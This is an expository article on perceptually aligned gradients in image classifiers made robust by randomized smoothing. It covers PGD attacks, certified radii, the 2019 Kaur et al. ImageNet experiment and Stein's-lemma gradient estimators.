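# Perceptually aligned gradients in classifiers made robust by randomized smoothing

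## Robust classifiers, Gaussian smoothing and what "perceptually aligned" means

Some image classifiers have perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that the pixel changes that most increase the score of a class look, to people, like that class. In an ordinary neural network, these changes look like static. Researchers first noticed the difference in networks trained to withstand deliberate tampering with the input. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, then reported aligned gradients in classifiers made robust instead by randomized smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the image.

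### Scores, gradients and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values and returns one number per class, called a logit, which can take any value. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these values over all classes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the probability of "terrier" can rise because the other logits fall, even if its own logit stays the same. Raising a class's probability is therefore a different objective from raising its logit.

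The input gradient is the derivative of one of these outputs with respect to every pixel. It has the same shape as the image, and a positive entry means that slightly brightening that pixel would raise the output. Among all tiny changes of a given length, the one in the direction of the gradient raises the output most. Backpropagation computes the input gradient in one backward pass, as it computes the weight gradients for training, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

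In ordinary networks, a few small steps along the gradient of the loss (the number that training tries to make small) usually produce an adversarial example, an image almost indistinguishable from the original that the network misclassifies. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker picks a starting image, a radius ε and a step size, then repeatedly computes the gradient at the current image, takes a step that raises the loss, and, if the result is outside the ball of radius ε around the starting image, moves it back to the nearest point of that ball. When the ball limits ordinary Euclidean distance (the ℓ2 norm), moving back just means shrinking the total change until its length is ε. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer raises that class's score instead of the loss. With a small ε, the procedure yields an attack that people cannot see. A large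 ε lets it change the picture substantially, so researchers use large values to test what a classifier's gradients look like when followed a long way.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, conjectured that projected gradient descent (PGD) is about as strong as an attack can be if it uses only gradients. As evidence, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the runs for each image ended at very similar loss values, with no outliers. In adversarial training, the developer runs PGD on the training images at each step to find the perturbations within a small radius that raise the loss most, then updates the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed images.

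Adversarial training gives partial protection. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the best network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attack, but a better attack might reduce it further. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore class adversarial training as an "empirical" defence. One attack's failure doesn't show that others will fail, and stronger attacks have broken many defences that once looked sound.

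### Averaging over noise

Randomized smoothing avoids that uncertainty by building a new classifier out of an old one. Let f be the base classifier, a network that ends in a softmax. The smoothed classifier is

f̂_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Here ε is a noise vector (the field also uses this letter for the radius in PGD), E is the average over all noise vectors, and N(0, σ²I) means that each pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.5 makes a large photograph very grainy, though a person can still make out its subject.

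The formula averages probabilities, which is called soft smoothing. In hard smoothing, the base classifier casts one vote per noisy copy, for its top class, and the smoothed score is the share of votes. Suppose there are two classes, and the base classifier gives "terrier" probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 on three noisy copies. Soft smoothing gives terrier a score of 0.5, and hard smoothing gives it two thirds. Cohen and colleagues certify the hard version, and Kaur and colleagues define their smoothed network in the soft form. Votes are yes-or-no outcomes, so textbook confidence intervals for proportions apply to them directly. But a vote stays constant until it flips, so backpropagation through it returns zero, whereas probabilities change a little with every pixel.

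No one can compute either average exactly, because no formula gives the integral of a deep network over all the possible noise. The noise has as many dimensions as the image has pixel values, which is 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The user therefore has to sample. The prediction procedure that Cohen and colleagues propose runs noisy copies of the image through the base classifier and returns the most common class if its lead is statistically clear. Otherwise it abstains. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, with σ = 0.25, a hundred copies took 0.15 seconds per image and gave 65% accuracy. The procedure abstained on 12% of images with a hundred copies and on 1% with ten thousand.

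### The certified radius

What smoothing buys is a guarantee. Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier returns the top class on a noisy copy of the image, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed prediction stays the same for every change to the image whose Euclidean length is below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, takes a probability and returns the threshold. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, because half the mass lies below the mean, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If σ = 0.5 and the top class wins 90% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the radius R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. A change of that length could move one pixel value by 163 of its 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixel values by about 5 levels each. The radius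 grows to 1.16 if the top class wins 99% of the votes, and drops to 0.13 if the split is 60% to 40%.

R is proportional to σ only if the probabilities stay fixed, so more noise is not always better. More noise hides more of the image, which lowers both p_A and accuracy on clean images. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images as correct at radius 0.5 using σ = 0.25, with a classifier that scored 67% on clean images. At radius 3 their best choice was σ = 1, which certified 12% and scored 44% on clean images.

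The guarantee is probabilistic because p_A is an estimate. The certification procedure uses 100 samples to guess the top class, then 100,000 new ones to bound p_A from below, and sets p_B to one minus that bound. It allows a 0.1% chance of error. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 samples the same class, the radius cannot get much beyond 4σ.

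The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it covers networks of any size and design. It is also tight, meaning that for any perturbation longer than R, there is some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed prediction flips. Real networks are more robust than this worst case. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with a PGD-style method, they found a successful change within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the images, and within twice the radius for 53%. Kaur and colleagues restate the theorem for soft smoothing, with average probabilities in place of vote shares; the proof relies on a limit to how fast the smoothed score can change as the image changes. R depends only on σ and two probabilities, so a large radius guarantees the prediction over a larger distance but doesn't determine what the gradient looks like.

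### Preparing the base classifier for noise

Smoothing an off-the-shelf network fails because the network has trained only on clean images and has no reason to classify noisy ones well. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a 224-by-224 image has a length of about 194, some three hundred times the radius of 0.64 in the example above, so noisy and clean photographs hardly overlap as sets of images. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) tested this on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 (a common 50-layer image network) and could certify only 4% of test images at radius 0.5.

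The usual remedy is noise training, in which the developer adds fresh Gaussian noise, at the same σ, to every training image and keeps the label. Other methods, such as adversarially training the smoothed classifier itself, reach higher certified accuracy. But noise training involves no adversary, which matters when asking whether adversarial training is what aligns gradients. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still describes noise-augmented training as typically necessary in practice for smoothing to give non-trivial certificates.

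Denoised smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged. Salman and colleagues put an image denoiser D in front of a pretrained network, so that the base classifier becomes f(D(x + ε)), and then smooth as before. The theorem still applies because it holds for any base classifier. They trained denoisers to reconstruct the clean image or to preserve the label that the classifier gives the clean image, and sometimes fine-tuned a reconstruction denoiser with the label objective. On the ResNet-50 above, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 4% to 33% when they could backpropagate through the classifier while training the denoiser, and to 31% when they could not and had to train against substitute networks. Training the classifier itself on noisy images instead gave 52%.

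Later work instead used diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn noise into pictures by removing it in steps. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) recounts that researchers moved to a single denoising step because running all the steps is slow and lets errors build up. Jeong and Shin (2023) explain in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* that subtracting the noisy image from the denoiser's output and dividing by σ² estimates the direction in which the noisy image would become more probable as an image. A denoiser therefore contains a lot of information about what natural pictures look like. If differentiating a denoised smoothed classifier produces a recognisable object, much of the effect may come from the denoiser, so the picture is weak evidence about averaging alone.

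Smoothing is still one of the main ways to certify large models, but it still takes a lot of computation. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, report that it takes around 2,000 runs of the network per input. In their ImageNet comparison at the small radius of 0.14, smoothing certified 56% of images correctly, against 35% for a method that analyses the network directly and needs a single run. The two methods used different architectures, so the gap is only indicative. Direct methods are improving. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks whose outputs cannot change faster than their inputs, and they report certificates that hold with certainty and need no sampling, for models of one to two billion parameters.

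### Three observations under one name

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, distinguish three phenomena that researchers have called "perceptually aligned gradients". They credit Kaur and colleagues with coining the phrase, and Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, with first observing the effect.

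One sense of "perceptually aligned" concerns a single gradient at a single image. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels for ordinary and adversarially trained networks, on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. They only clipped and rescaled the values for display. The adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other features that people find relevant, while the ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise. They suggested that because people ignore small pixel changes, networks trained to ignore the same changes end up relying on features closer to the ones people use. They called these experiments exploratory and acknowledged that Ross and Doshi-Velez had already reported more human-aligned gradients in networks trained with a penalty on the input gradient.

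In another, generative sense, gradients are perceptually aligned if following the gradient of a class's score for many steps from some starting image makes an object of that class appear. The same paper by Tsipras and colleagues showed an early form of this, in which PGD with an ε much larger than the one used in training turned test images into passable members of another class. Santurkar and colleagues extended it to image synthesis in 2019. Kaur and colleagues use the term in this generative sense, which is a stricter requirement than a good-looking gradient map. Each new gradient comes from an image that earlier steps have already altered, so the gradients have to stay useful well away from natural photographs. A network's gradients could outline a dog that is already in the picture but fail to produce one when followed from another image.

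The last concerns averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image, a technique known as SmoothGrad. The averaged gradients tend to look sharper than the raw gradient of the same network. Srinivas and colleagues include the technique because such an average is the gradient of a smoothed classifier. The base network may be an ordinary one trained without noise, in which case it has next to no certified robustness, going by the ResNet-50 figures above.

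Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers with an objective that directly rewards aligned gradients, and these models withstood attacks significantly better. Srinivas and colleagues think Ganz and colleagues used "perceptually aligned" in the single-gradient sense. On that reading, the result does not settle whether a classifier that can generate images must be robust. For years, researchers judged all three kinds of alignment by looking at pictures, and Srinivas and colleagues blame this reliance on purely qualitative criteria for the slow progress in explaining the effect.

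## The 2019 ImageNet experiment with a smoothed ResNet-50

Kaur and colleagues tested whether alignment in the generative sense, where following a class's gradient makes an object of that class appear, depends on adversarial training. The striking examples so far had come from adversarially trained networks, so it was unclear whether the effect came from robustness itself or from something peculiar to adversarial training. The team used smoothing with noise training, which involves no adversary, and report that the effect appears there too. They take this as support for the hypothesis that perceptually aligned gradients "may be a general property of robust classifiers".

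### The recipe they copied

The procedure comes from *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, by Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019). They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using seven PGD steps per training image to find harmful perturbations of length up to 3. They then generated pictures with that one network, without further training.

The experiment generates an image of a given class by starting from a random seed image and running PGD to lower the cross-entropy loss for that class, which is minus the logarithm of the class's probability. PGD takes 60 steps of length 1 and stays within a distance of ε = 40 from the seed. On a 224-by-224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of length 40 spread evenly would move every value by about 0.1. The same change could instead move about an eighth of the values by 0.3 each, which is enough to paint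 an object over part of a photograph.

The seed has to be random because PGD always produces the same picture from the same starting image and class. Santurkar and colleagues fit a multivariate Gaussian to the training images of each class, using the mean of every pixel value and the covariance of every pair, and draw seeds from it. For full-size images the covariance matrix would have over 22 billion entries, so they first shrink the images by a factor of four in each direction, to 56 by 56, and then enlarge each seed by repeating each pixel in a four-by-four block. A seed has the typical colours of the class and roughly the right layout of light and dark. It has no outlined object, because means and pairwise covariances can't encode one, so the features that make the final picture recognisable as an armadillo or a piggy bank have to come from the classifier's gradients.

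Santurkar and colleagues evaluated the generated pictures with the Inception Score, which is higher when a separate pretrained classifier assigns each picture to a class with high confidence and the pictures together cover many classes. Over 50,000 ImageNet samples, the robust classifier scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator, and 331.9 for real training images. BigGAN's pictures were slightly larger, at 256 by 256. On CIFAR-10, BigGAN scored higher than the robust classifier, at 9.22 to 7.5.

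The robust classifier's high Inception Score on ImageNet overstates the quality of its images. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and where lower is better, it scored 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the mismatch to their samples being essentially adversarial examples, which tend to fool other networks as well. The scoring classifier therefore makes very confident predictions on them, so an image can get a high Inception Score partly for reasons that no human viewer would notice.

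They also found that the network's gradients could be used to generate plausible images of a thousand classes, even though it classified only 45% of ImageNet test images correctly. They trained more ResNet-50s the same way on smaller sets of photographs, and used them to fill in blanked-out patches and to turn horses into zebras in images. Adversarially trained classifiers have since helped with image generation. For example, *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses one to steer a generative model towards a chosen class, because the classifier's gradients should add features that people associate with that class.

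### Climbing the average logit

Kaur and colleagues kept the architecture, the dataset and the radius of 40, but replaced the adversarially trained network with a smoothed one. Their base classifier is a ResNet-50 from an earlier paper by Cohen and colleagues, trained on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise (Cohen is an author of both papers). Most of the experiments use σ = 0.5 for both the training noise and the smoothing. In the earlier paper, the smoothed version of this network classified 57% of clean test images correctly.

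Each step of the procedure draws 20 noise vectors and adds each to a separate copy of the current image. It runs the copies through the network, backpropagates from the target class's logit to the pixels of each copy, and averages the 20 gradients. It then rescales the average to a length of 0.7 and adds it to the image. If the image is now more than 40 away from the starting image, the step shrinks the total change back to 40. The final picture is the result of 300 such steps.

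Because the gradient is rescaled, only its direction matters. An image needs at least 58 steps of this size to reach the edge of the ball, and 300 steps could cover a path of length 210. Most of the PGD steps can therefore take place near the edge, where making one change larger means making another smaller. Each image requires 6,000 forward and backward passes through the network, a hundred times as many as in the original recipe.

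| | Adversarially trained network | Smoothed network |
|---|---|---|
| Base network | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 |
| Training | on PGD perturbations of length up to 3 | on images with Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 |
| Quantity that PGD raises | log-probability of the target class | average target logit over the noise |
| Noisy copies per step | none | 20 |
| Radius ε | 40 | 40 |
| Steps and step length | 60 of length 1 | 300 of length 0.7 |
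| Published score | Inception Score 259.0, Fréchet distance 36.0 | none |

The quantity that PGD raises is the most consequential difference. Writing z_t for the base classifier's logit for the target class t, Kaur and colleagues maximize

E[z_t(x + ε)], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

This is the expected-logit objective. The direct translation of the original recipe would instead minimize the smoothed classifier's cross-entropy loss, −log E[f(x + ε)_t], where f(x + ε)_t is the base classifier's probability for class t on a noisy copy. The two objectives can rank images differently. Suppose there are three noisy copies and two classes, and the rival class's logit is 3 on every copy. If the target's logits are 4, 4 and 4, its average logit is 4, it wins all three votes, and its average probability is 0.73. If they are 12, 0 and 0, the average logit is still 4, but the target wins only one vote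 and its average probability is 0.36. A very large logit on one noisy copy can make up for failure on the others because logits have no upper limit, while probabilities cannot exceed 1.

The gradient of the average logit weights every noisy copy equally and ignores all other classes. With cross-entropy, raising the log-probability of "terrier" on a photograph of a cat also lowers the logits of the classes that currently have high probability, so part of each step erases the cat. Cross-entropy also takes the logarithm of an average over the copies, so its gradient weights each copy by its share of the total target probability. If the target has probability 0.01 on one copy and 0.0001 on another, the first gets 99% of their combined weight. Early on, when the image looks nothing like the target, a cross-entropy step with 20 copies may depend mostly on one or two of them.

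Kaur and colleagues tried both objectives and thought that the pictures from the average logit looked more like the target class, so they used it for almost everything else. The uneven weighting described above could be part of the reason, but the comparison can't establish that. The cross-entropy pictures could also have been worse because they were made with steps of length 2.0 instead of 0.7, or because the estimate of the cross-entropy gradient is biased, while the one for the average logit isn't. The cross-entropy estimate came from Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*.

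### What the pictures looked like

The main comparison uses the same starting photographs for three networks and pushes each photograph towards a chosen target class. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the result is a grainy version of the original photograph. The target class appears with both the adversarially trained network, as earlier work had found, and the smoothed network. The ordinary network's steps had length 2.8, four times as long as the others', but this difference matters little here. Researchers had tried for years to draw classes from ordinary networks by gradient ascent, and Santurkar and colleagues list several papers that had to add hand-made or learned constraints on the image to get presentable results.

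Kaur and colleagues then generated pictures from scratch, starting from seeds drawn from a Gaussian fitted to each class. The pictures contain textures and parts of the target class but often don't form a single coherent scene. They give the example of a solar dish that comes out as several overlapping dishes. This could happen with either objective, because a classifier's score includes no count of objects, and more dish-like patterns generally mean more evidence for "solar dish". A photograph gives PGD an existing object to modify, whereas a blurry seed has no single obvious place to put one.

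#### More noise gives one object instead of scattered parts

Kaur and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment with noise levels σ of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. PGD scatters features of the target class over the image at low noise but tends to produce one coherent object at high noise.

A plausible cause is that larger features survive noise better. Averaging a two-by-two block of pixels halves the noise, which Cohen and colleagues use to argue that larger images tolerate larger σ. Averaging a four-by-four block divides the noise by four, so these averages at σ = 1.0 are as clean as single pixels at σ = 0.25. High noise hides fine fur texture but leaves the outline of a whole dog visible, so a network trained at high noise has to rely on larger shapes, and its gradients would then show them.

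The smoothed classifiers' accuracy on clean images fell from 67% to 57% to 44% as the noise level rose, so the least accurate one produced the most coherent objects. This is consistent with the result for the adversarially trained network, which had 45% accuracy and also produced coherent objects.

The comparison cannot separate the effect of smoothing from that of training noise, because Cohen and colleagues trained a separate network for each σ, with training noise equal to smoothing noise. They matched the two because certified accuracy dropped when they trained a network at a different noise level and smoothed it at σ = 0.5, and it dropped more when the training noise was too low than when it was too high. The three columns of pictures therefore come from three different networks, each smoothed by a different amount. The visible differences between them could come entirely from the training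 noise or entirely from the smoothing.

#### Twenty noisy copies are enough, and one almost is

The experiment compared 1, 5, 20, 25, 50 and 75 noisy copies per step, and the pictures hardly changed beyond 20. Even one copy gave a recognisable picture, only a little less developed. Kaur and colleagues mention a terrier that has fewer ears with one copy than with many. "Developed" evidently means that more of the target class's features appear, even if an anatomically correct dog would have fewer of them.

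Attacks on smoothed classifiers need more noisy copies per step than generating images does. Salman and colleagues attacked smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers with small perturbations, and with one noisy copy per step their attack was weaker than plain PGD on the base network. The attack kept improving as they raised the number of copies to 128. Their objective and dataset were different, but the contrast suggests that a gradient too noisy for a precise attack can still be good enough to produce an image of a dog. Viewers may also miss improvements in the gradient that would raise an attack's success rate.

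The experiment doesn't separate two possible explanations for why one noisy copy per step works so well. One is that averaging happens across the 300 steps. If each step draws fresh noise, errors in individual steps partly cancel, and a run with one copy per step still uses 300 noisy copies in total. The other is that the gradient of a noise-trained network at a single noisy image is already well aligned, and averaging only makes it less noisy. In that case, the pictures are mostly a result of how the base network was trained, and the smoothing used for certification adds little to them.

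#### Adversarial training on top adds nothing visible

Salman and colleagues had also combined the two kinds of robustness in a method they call SmoothAdv. For each training image, they search for a small perturbation that most lowers the smoothed classifier's probability for the correct class, which they estimate from a few noisy copies. They then train the base network on noisy copies of the perturbed image. Attacking the base network directly during training, as standard adversarial training does, gave noticeably worse certificates. On ImageNet, the best SmoothAdv models certified 56% of images at radius 0.5 and 28% at radius 2, against 49% and 19% for noise training alone.

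Kaur and colleagues generated the same kinds of images with SmoothAdv networks and with noise-trained ones, at σ of 0.5 and 1.0, and saw no large difference in quality. They reasonably stayed with the noise-trained network so that no one could attribute the effect to adversarial training. The SmoothAdv networks are clearly more robust, so they should have produced better images if alignment improved steadily with robustness. Either it doesn't, at least in this range, or comparing images side by side is too coarse to detect the improvement.

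### Is it a general property of robust classifiers?

The ordinary network produces grain and the smoothed one produces terriers, a difference so obvious that it doesn't need a statistical test. This shows that adversarial training is not necessary for generative alignment. Kaur and colleagues make a much larger claim when they say that alignment may be a general property of robust classifiers.

The evidence for perceptually aligned gradients in the smoothed network is entirely visual. The study reported no metric and used no human raters, so it is unknown how often a viewer would name the intended class, or whether the smoothed network generates better or worse images than the adversarially trained one. Later papers don't always make this clear. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), a paper on explaining a classifier's decisions by editing its inputs, cites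 the 2019 study among work in which robust models' gradients "align with human perceptual judgments", though the only judgments in the study are those of its authors and readers. An Inception Score wouldn't have settled much, because adversarial images easily inflate it. The Fréchet distance would have allowed a comparison with the earlier recipe, which scored 36.0, and so would asking people to label the images.

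The experiment also covers only one architecture, one dataset and one way of measuring distance. Santurkar and colleagues had already trained a network to tell horses from zebras while resisting changes bounded in the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the largest change to any single pixel value. When they used it to turn zebras into horses, the translation didn't behave as expected, because the network had apparently come to associate "horse" with blue sky. Similar networks trained to resist changes of small Euclidean length did well on the same photographs. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the failure to the simplicity of a two-class task and expect richer datasets to fix it. Robustness can keep a classifier from relying on patterns too faint for people to notice, but blue sky is easy to notice, so a robust classifier can still rely on it and have gradients that highlight the wrong feature.

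#### The certificate is about something else

The robustness guarantee covers the smoothed classifier's prediction, but Kaur and colleagues climbed the average logit. The Lipschitz bound behind the certificate does not cover the average logit, because logits are unbounded. Base classifiers that produce the same smoothed classifier can also have very different average-logit gradients. Adding any function g(x) of the image to all thousand logits of the base classifier leaves every probability on every noisy copy unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. The smoothed classifier keeps the same accuracy and certified radii, but the gradient of the average logit changes by the average gradient of g. One could choose g so that the gradient for "terrier" looks like static or an unrelated object such as a teapot.

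*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* credits Srinivas and Fleuret with showing in 2021 that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its loss and accuracy stay the same. Similarly, no theorem could prove that a certified classifier has aligned logit gradients, because networks with the same certificate can have very different logit gradients. The 2019 logit-gradient pictures are therefore an empirical finding about what ordinary training happens to produce. The cross-entropy pictures are better evidence about the robust classifier itself because they depend only on its probabilities, but they resembled the target class less.

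The certified radius is also much smaller than the distance PGD can travel. At σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 29% of test images at radius 1.5 and none at radius 2, since their procedure cannot certify anything beyond about 1.9 at that noise level. PGD moves 0.7 per step and can go as far as 40, so the certificate covers at most the first two of its 300 steps. The pictures come from outside the region the guarantee covers. Whatever makes the classifier robust near photographs might also give it useful gradients far away, as the general claim requires, but the certified radius is no evidence of that.

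#### Two changes at once

The smoothed network had both noise in training and averaging over noise afterwards, while the ordinary network had neither, so comparing them doesn't show which one aligns the gradients. To separate the two effects, one would have to test an ordinary network with its gradients averaged over noise, and a noise-trained network differentiated at the clean image without averaging. The runs with one noisy copy per step come close to the second test, but they still add noise to the input and may average over noise across steps.

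The effects of noise training and averaging are hard to separate even in principle, because noise training also acts on the average. As Cohen and colleagues explain, noise training lowers the average, over noisy copies of an image, of minus the log-probability of the correct label. Because the logarithm is concave, this quantity is at least minus the logarithm of the average probability, which is the loss of the smoothed classifier. Noise training therefore lowers an upper bound on that loss. In effect, the base network learns to make its smoothed version classify well, and any alignment in the smoothed version may already be present in the base network by the end of training.

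There is also a theoretical reason to suspect that training with noise produces the aligned gradients. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) shows that the rate at which the noise-training loss changes as the noise level rises has the form of a gradient-alignment objective, relating the model's input gradients to the distribution of noisy images in each class. The paper presents this as matching what Kaur and colleagues saw. The derivation concerns the training loss and doesn't depend on averaging at test time. However, it holds for any network weights, trained or not, so it identifies a quantity that training could act on but doesn't prove that a trained network ends up with perceptually aligned gradients.

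Kaur and colleagues don't explain the mechanism, but they hope their results will inspire research into the link between perceptually aligned gradients and robustness. They chose between their two objectives by how the images looked, without a theory of why the average logit should produce better ones. Some later work casts doubt on whether aligned gradients are a general property of robust classifiers. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, naming the middle regime after the Bayes classifier, the best one possible for the data. They find that both alignment and accuracy depend on the regime. If so, whether a robust classifier has aligned gradients depends on how robust it is. The 2019 study varied σ by a factor of four across three networks and found recognisable images from all of them. This is consistent with all three lying in a favourable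 range, but it is little evidence of where that range ends.

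## Estimating the gradient with Stein's lemma

Kaur and colleagues obtained their gradients by backpropagation, which returns zero for hard smoothing because the network votes for a single class on each noisy copy of the image. The share of votes for a class still changes smoothly with the image, so it has a gradient. Stein's lemma expresses that gradient as an average over the network's outputs, which can be estimated without backpropagation. The estimate is right on average, but for ImageNet-sized photographs it is mostly noise unless the user takes hundreds of thousands of samples.

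### Differentiating the noise instead of the network

Let F(x) be the base classifier's score for one class at the image x, either a probability or a vote of 0 or 1. Let δ be a noise vector drawn from N(0, σ²I), written δ to keep it apart from the radius ε. The smoothed score is G(x) = E[F(x + δ)], or, as an integral,

G(x) = ∫ F(x + δ) φ(δ) dδ,

where φ is the Gaussian density, proportional to exp(−‖δ‖²/2σ²). In this form x sits inside the network, so differentiating seems to require the network's own gradient. Substituting the noisy image t = x + δ moves x out of the network:

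G(x) = ∫ F(t) φ(t − x) dt.

Now only the density depends on x, and its derivative is simple: ∇ₓφ(t − x) = φ(t − x)(t − x)/σ². Differentiating under the integral and switching back to δ = t − x gives

∇G(x) = E[δ F(x + δ)]/σ².

The estimate weights each noise vector by the score the network gives the image with that noise added. If the network scores "terrier" higher on the copies where the noise brightened a certain pixel, the gradient is positive at that pixel.

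If F is differentiable, one can also differentiate the first integral directly, which gives ∇G(x) = E[∇F(x + δ)]. Setting the two results equal gives Stein's lemma:

E[∇F(x + δ)] = E[δ F(x + δ)]/σ².

The same result follows in one step from integration by parts, which moves the derivative from F to the density. The density's gradient is −δφ(δ)/σ², and the boundary terms vanish because the density falls to zero quickly. The left side is the average gradient over noisy copies of the input, so some explanation methods, which compute this average, obtain the gradient of a smoothed classifier.

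Differentiating under the integral sign needs justification when F is discontinuous. In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) justify this step for any base classifier with scores between 0 and 1. The absolute value of every derivative of the Gaussian density has a finite integral, so the integrals converge and the smoothed score has derivatives of every order. They also prove that the smoothed score's Taylor series around any image converges to the score everywhere, so in principle all the derivatives at one image determine the smoothed score of every other image.

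#### Why the formula works for votes

Suppose a classifier takes a single pixel as input and outputs 1 if the pixel is brighter than 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If the pixel's brightness is exactly 0.5 and we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5, half of the noisy copies are classified as 1. Brightening the pixel slightly raises that share at a rate of 0.399/0.5, where 0.399 is the height of the standard Gaussian curve at its centre, or about 0.80 per unit of brightness.

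Backpropagation misses this because the vote is flat at every noisy copy except one that lands exactly on the threshold, which has probability zero. The average of any number of backpropagated gradients is therefore 0. In Stein's formula, copies with positive noise contribute δ and copies with negative noise contribute 0, so the average is 0.399 × 0.5, or about 0.20. Dividing by σ² = 0.25 gives the correct answer, 0.80. The lemma's left side fails for votes because all the change happens at the jump, where F has no derivative, but the right side still works because it only needs the values of F.

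One could instead soften the votes by multiplying the logits by a factor β before the softmax, as Salman and colleagues describe. At β = 1 the probabilities are the network's ordinary ones, and as β grows they approach one-class votes. Salman and colleagues expected a larger β to bring the attack's objective closer to the hard classifier but make the optimization increasingly ill-behaved. Their experiments used β = 1, and they found that adversarial examples for the soft smoothed classifier also work well against the hard one.

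### Three ways to estimate the gradient

All three estimators draw m noise vectors δ₁, …, δₘ and run the network on m noisy copies.

| Estimator | Formula | Cost | Bias | Hard votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, for ∇G | (1/m) Σ ∇F(x + δᵢ) | m forward and m backward passes | none | returns zero |
| Plug-in, for the gradient of −log G | −∇ log[(1/m) Σ F(x + δᵢ)] | m forward and m backward passes | yes, shrinking as m grows | returns zero |
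| Stein, for ∇G | (1/m) Σ δᵢ F(x + δᵢ)/σ² | m forward passes | none | works |

Kaur and colleagues used the backpropagation estimator, replacing F with the target's logit. Salman and colleagues used the plug-in estimator for their attack on smoothed classifiers. They used 1 to 8 noisy copies per step during adversarial training, where each extra copy slows training, and up to 128 when testing a finished model's robustness. The Stein estimator saves memory as well as time, since the network doesn't have to store its intermediate values for a backward pass. It also works when the user can see only the predicted label.

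The plug-in estimator is biased because the logarithm of an average isn't the average of the logarithms. Suppose the class has probability 0.9 on half of the noisy copies and 0.1 on the other half. The smoothed probability is 0.5, and its negative logarithm is 0.69. With one noisy copy, the plug-in loss is either 0.11 or 2.30, and its average is 1.20.

The plug-in estimate works out to −Σ∇F(x + δᵢ) divided by ΣF(x + δᵢ), which is the backpropagation estimate of ∇G with its sign reversed and its length changed. PGD with steps of fixed length discards the length, so the bias doesn't affect the steps. The bias therefore probably doesn't explain why Kaur and colleagues' cross-entropy images looked less like the target class than their average-logit images did.

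### The logarithm of an average and the average of a logarithm

To attack a smoothed classifier, Salman and colleagues search a small ball around a photograph for the image x that maximizes −log E[F(x + δ)], where F is the probability of the correct class and δ is Gaussian noise. They warn against maximizing the similar-looking E[−log F(x + δ)], which averages the losses on the noisy copies. They explain that this finds an adversarial example for the base classifier that survives Gaussian noise, whereas only the first objective directly lowers the smoothed classifier's probability for the correct class. Cohen and colleagues had tried the second objective and found it ineffective.

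Suppose the correct class has probability 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.001 on another. An attacker can either lower the 0.9 to 0.5 or lower the 0.001 to 0.00001. The first change cuts the average probability from 0.45 to 0.25, and the second leaves it almost unchanged. But the average of −log F rises from 3.5 to 3.8 with the first change and to 5.8 with the second. An attacker who maximizes the average loss therefore puts effort into copies that the base classifier already gets wrong.

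The average loss weights every copy's log-probability gradient equally instead of favouring the copies where the class still has a high probability. With only one copy, the two objectives give the same step, which is consistent with the weakness of Salman and colleagues' attack when it uses one noisy copy per step.

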